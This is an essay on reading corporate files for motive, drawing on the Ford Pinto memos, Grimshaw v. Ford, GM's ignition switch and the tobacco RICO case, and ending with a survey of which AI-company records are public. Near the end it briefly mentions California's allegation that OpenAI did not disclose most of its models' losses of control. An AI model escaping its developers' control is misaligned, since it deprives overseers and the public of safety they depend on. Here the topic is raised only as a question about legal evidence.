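The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford sold from September 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, and some Pintos caught fire when hit from behind. *Pinto Madness* (1977), an article by the journalist Mark Dowie in Mother Jones, made this a national scandal. By his account, Ford was losing small-car buyers to Volkswagen and developed the Pinto in 25 months instead of the usual 43. Crash tests revealed the weak tank before the launch, but Ford had already begun making the factory tooling, and executives went ahead. Dowie wrote that Ford then didn't change the tank for years because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found that fixing it wasn't profitable.

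In a seven-page memo about deaths from fuel leaks and fires, Ford's staff compared the cost of an $11 part with the value of the harm it would prevent.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Burn injuries prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 × $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | $49.53 million |
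| Cost of the part | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |

The cost was almost three times the benefit. Material from the Australian business school AGSM gives the same calculation and the usual conclusion: "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto."

### What Ford wrote the memo for

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, re-examined the story in 1991 in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Page (2002) summarises his findings in *A Voice of Reason*. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to oppose a proposed rule about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles in the memo were all those across the industry that the rule would have affected. That number should have made readers suspicious, because Ford never built more than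 about 545,000 Pintos in a year.

The memo also can't explain the Pinto's original design, because Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, about three years after the car went on sale. Its value of $200,000 for a life came from NHTSA, which had published a figure of $200,725 the year before, including $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. A company fighting an expensive rule would probably have argued in the regulator's own terms whether or not its leaders cared about safety, so the memo is almost no evidence either way about why Ford built the Pinto as it did.

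Ford's cost-benefit analysis is better evidence of how the company lobbied, because some of its assumptions were very favourable to Ford. Ford assumed one injury for every death in car fires, but Dowie cited a burn specialist's estimate of ten. That estimate raises the number of injuries from 180 to 1,800 and the benefit to about $158 million, which exceeds the cost. Page, who mostly agrees with Schwartz, considers Ford's figure of $67,000 for a serious burn extraordinarily low.

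The value placed on a life matters just as much. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, criticises carmakers for valuing a life at roughly what courts awarded for a death, when they should have based the value on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Using that method, the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million in 2014, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 money. A value of about $690,000 per life would have been enough to justify the $11 part.

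### How dangerous the Pinto was

Schwartz also reported that the Pinto's death rate in 1975 and 1976 was about the same as those of the AMC Gremlin, the Chevrolet Vega and the Datsun 510, and lower than those of the Volkswagen Beetle and the Toyota Corolla. Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on the road and 1.9% of those in fatal accidents with a fire. The Pinto did somewhat worse than the average small car only in deaths from fires after rear-end collisions.

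But only that last comparison tests the fuel tank. By Schwartz's figures, about 4% of fatal accidents involved a fire, and about 15% of those fires followed a rear-end collision, so about 0.6% of fatal accidents involved such a fire. A tank that doubled the risk of these accidents would barely have changed the car's overall death rate, so an ordinary overall rate doesn't show that the tank was safe.

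However, NHTSA found only 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires up to mid-1977, and didn't establish how many of those people would have survived the crash without a fire. Dowie had claimed that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. Schwartz rejected the description of the car as a "firetrap", though he thought a jury could reasonably find its fuel system too dangerous.

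### The evidence in Grimshaw v. Ford

In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger Ford struck it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. According to Page, $125 million was the amount jurors believed Ford had saved by delaying a safety feature. Gray's family received about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Some accounts say the two sides negotiated that reduction, but the law firm Horvitz & Levy has corrected this claim.

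An appeal court upheld the result in 1981. Justice Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, set out evidence that did concern the Pinto's tank. In Ford's own tests at 21 miles per hour, the tank broke open and leaked. Cars that Ford had modified passed similar tests, and the modifications were cheap:

- a smooth axle housing, without bolts that could pierce the tank, cost $2.10;
- a shield between the housing and the tank cost $2.35;
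- a nylon bladder inside the tank cost between $5.25 and $8;
- a package of a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more space around the tank cost $15.30.

The package would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray. It would have added less than 1% to the price of a car that Ford wanted to sell for no more than $2,000. Although Schwartz criticized the myth, he concluded that a reasonable person could fault Ford for rejecting about $9 of improvements because of their cost.

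Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that top managers knew about the tank and went ahead to save money. Copp had lost his job at Ford, which might have biased him against the company, but other evidence supported him. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. In April 1971 a group vice-president chaired a meeting on how much Ford could save by delaying even minimal fixes. The engineers' report for the meeting recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a protective layer or bladder.

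This report is much stronger evidence than the memo. It was about fuel systems in Ford's own cars, it reached people who could order a change, and it gave money as the reason for waiting. Ford built Gray's car six months later. The report doesn't explain the original design, because the Pinto was already on sale when it was written. Tamura was also reviewing a jury's verdict, which meant resolving every conflict in the evidence in favour of the side that had won.

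### Whether anyone at Ford decided

Some scholars think even Schwartz's version gives too much importance to individual choices. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) used original documents and interviews to argue that there "never was a 'decision'" to sell an unsafe car. In their view, the Pinto came out of the routine work of separate departments, and the usual story neglects the industry and its regulators. Vaughan reached a similar conclusion about the Challenger disaster.

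That is plausible for the design, since styling determined where the tank went and engineers approved their own components one at a time. It is less convincing for the period after April 1971, when senior managers had figures for the cost of the fixes and the savings from delay. Discussing those figures doesn't prove that they made a decision, but leaving the tank unchanged afterward comes close to making one.

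There is also a dispute about whether Ford was unusual. Dowie called Ford's way of deciding "typical of the U.S. auto industry generally", but he also called the Pinto the worst case of all. Two comparisons support a claim about Ford in particular. Dowie quoted a retired NASA safety chief who could name more than 40 European and Japanese models with safer tank positions. According to Tamura, the Pinto had far less space behind its axle to absorb a crash than any other American car.

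In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three deaths in another Pinto. Ford's lawyers had shown films in which a Chevrolet van hit several rival small cars and did similar damage. But those crashes were violent enough to wreck every small car, so the films couldn't show which one had the weakest fuel tank at 25 miles per hour.

Schwartz's defence of cost-cutting in general is stronger. Every carmaker stops adding safety features at some point, and he noted that savings on the fuel system kept the Pinto affordable for more people. But buyers couldn't weigh that trade-off themselves, because Ford hadn't told them that the tank failed at 21 miles per hour.

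### Files written with lawsuits in mind

Juries tend to punish companies for writing such comparisons down, so companies can learn not to. Viscusi describes a memo in which General Motors told staff to avoid words including "defect", "safety" and "you're toast". GM was then selling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position. This cut the power and could disable the airbags. GM officials classed the fault as a "convenience" issue. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't begin one until 2014.

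GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch. Valued at $9.1 million each, those deaths alone come to $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. GM has not published an estimate of the lives at risk, and nobody outside the company knows whether it made one. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits contributed to this culture, though he says the causal link is unknown.

Bland files are weak evidence of innocence if the company trained its staff to write blandly. A memo that weighs lives against costs may come from the more careful company, because someone there at least asked how many people would die.

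### How a court read the tobacco files

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under RICO, a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006, in United States v. Philip Morris, that the companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about smoking. Much of her opinion, which was more than 1,600 pages long, came from the companies' own files.

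Under RICO, she had to find that there was a common enterprise and that each defendant had committed at least two fraudulent acts as part of it, so she couldn't simply treat the industry as one wrongdoer.

The evidence for a common scheme dates back to December 1953, when the heads of the leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer. They turned to a public relations firm, and the next month they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also set up a joint research body, which Kessler found had served mainly to make it seem unsettled whether smoking was harmful. In 1972 an official of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the strategy in a memo as "creating doubt about the health charge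 without actually denying it".

Other files showed what particular companies knew. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research and reported that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In the early 1980s scientists at Philip Morris found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped them from publishing and closed the laboratory in 1984. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

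Kessler treated Liggett, the smallest of the main manufacturers, differently from the others. She found that it had left the conspiracy, and she imposed no remedies on it. In 1997 Liggett had admitted that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. It faced the same market as the other companies, so its admission shows that they had an alternative. The admission is weaker evidence of conscience, because it was part of a deal to settle lawsuits that threatened to ruin Liggett.

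Experts explained the science so that Kessler could judge the companies' statements against it. The epidemiologist Jonathan Samet explained how researchers had established that smoking causes disease, Neal Benowitz explained nicotine addiction, and the historian Allan Brandt compared the industry's public statements with what scientists knew at the time. All three testified about subjects they had studied, as Rule 702 requires. Kessler drew the conclusions about intent herself, finding that the companies had sold cigarettes "with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

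The tobacco companies objected that the judge had combined what one employee knew with what another said. It is hard to say that a company lied if a chemist knew a statement was false but the spokesman who made it didn't. In 2009 the appeal court upheld most of her ruling. It didn't need to decide whether a company can lie in that way, because the evidence allowed her to infer that senior people responsible for the statements knew they were false. The same problem could arise in California's suit against OpenAI, where different teams saw different warning signs.

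In 2004 Kessler fined Philip Morris and its parent company $2.75 million because senior staff had failed to keep emails she had ordered them to preserve. She also found that tobacco companies had involved lawyers in scientific research partly so they could withhold the results as confidential legal advice.

The tobacco ruling is an imperfect model for the dispute about AI. Kessler found that cigarette companies had coordinated a fraud. The industry-wide claim about AI doesn't require coordination, so the lack of an AI equivalent of the Plaza Hotel meeting isn't evidence against it. AI companies also publicize the dangers of their products, while cigarette makers denied theirs. The closest parallel would be a developer whose private test results were much worse than its published ones. California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its losses of control, which would be a partial parallel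 if the undisclosed cases were serious.

### Reading a document for motive

Schwartz corrected the Pinto story by asking what the memo was for. How much a document shows about motive also depends on who could act on it, what those people knew, and what similar companies did.

| | Pinto memo, 1973 | Ford's report on delaying fixes, 1971 | Brown & Williamson lawyer's memo, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To argue against a federal rule on rollovers | To plan when to spend money on fuel systems | To advise on the response to a coming government report on smoking |
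| Who could act on it | The regulator | Senior managers at the meeting | The company's leaders |
| What they knew | Estimated harm and cost across the industry | Failed crash tests and the price of fixes | That nicotine was addictive |
| What similar companies did | Also opposed stricter fuel-system rules | Disputed, though some foreign cars had safer tanks | Denied addiction until Liggett's admission |

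The 1971 report best supports a charge that one company traded safety for money. The lawyer's memo shows very clearly what the company knew, but that knowledge became evidence of deceit only after the company's later denials.

### Which AI company records are public

Outsiders can answer some of the same questions about AI developers from published material, but the records of actual decisions are mostly missing.

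| What a reader needs | Public | Mostly not public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a document | Finished frameworks, system cards and share prospectuses | Drafts, lawyers' comments and the reasons for changes |
| Who decided | Names of directors and the formal powers of committees | Minutes, votes and safety advice that leaders rejected |
| What they knew | Published tests, companies' accounts of incidents, and METR's reviews with some evidence removed | Full test results, internal forecasts and warnings from staff |
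| What similar companies did | Release dates and the incidents each company has disclosed | Time allowed for each test, which tests had monitoring, and refused requests for computing power |

Musk v. Altman added a few internal records, including Brockman's notes and Sutskever's deposition, but they mostly concern money, control and trust. In Ford's 1971 report, decision-makers weighed a known safety measure against the cost of waiting for it. No similar document from an AI company appears to be public. For GPT-4o, such a document might be a launch plan comparing one week of tests with three. For Anthropic, it might be a February 2026 board paper estimating how long the old policy would have forced the company to pause.

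Governments hold some records that the public can't see. Under California's law on frontier developers, the largest companies must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Discovery in the suits by California and the Raine family could produce much more, but judges often let companies keep commercial secrets sealed, and either case could settle before anyone outside it reads the files. Bonta could, however, ask OpenAI to make internal documents public as part of a settlement. When cigarette companies settled with Minnesota and other states in 1998, they agreed to give the public access to millions of pages of internal documents, many of which Kessler later relied on.
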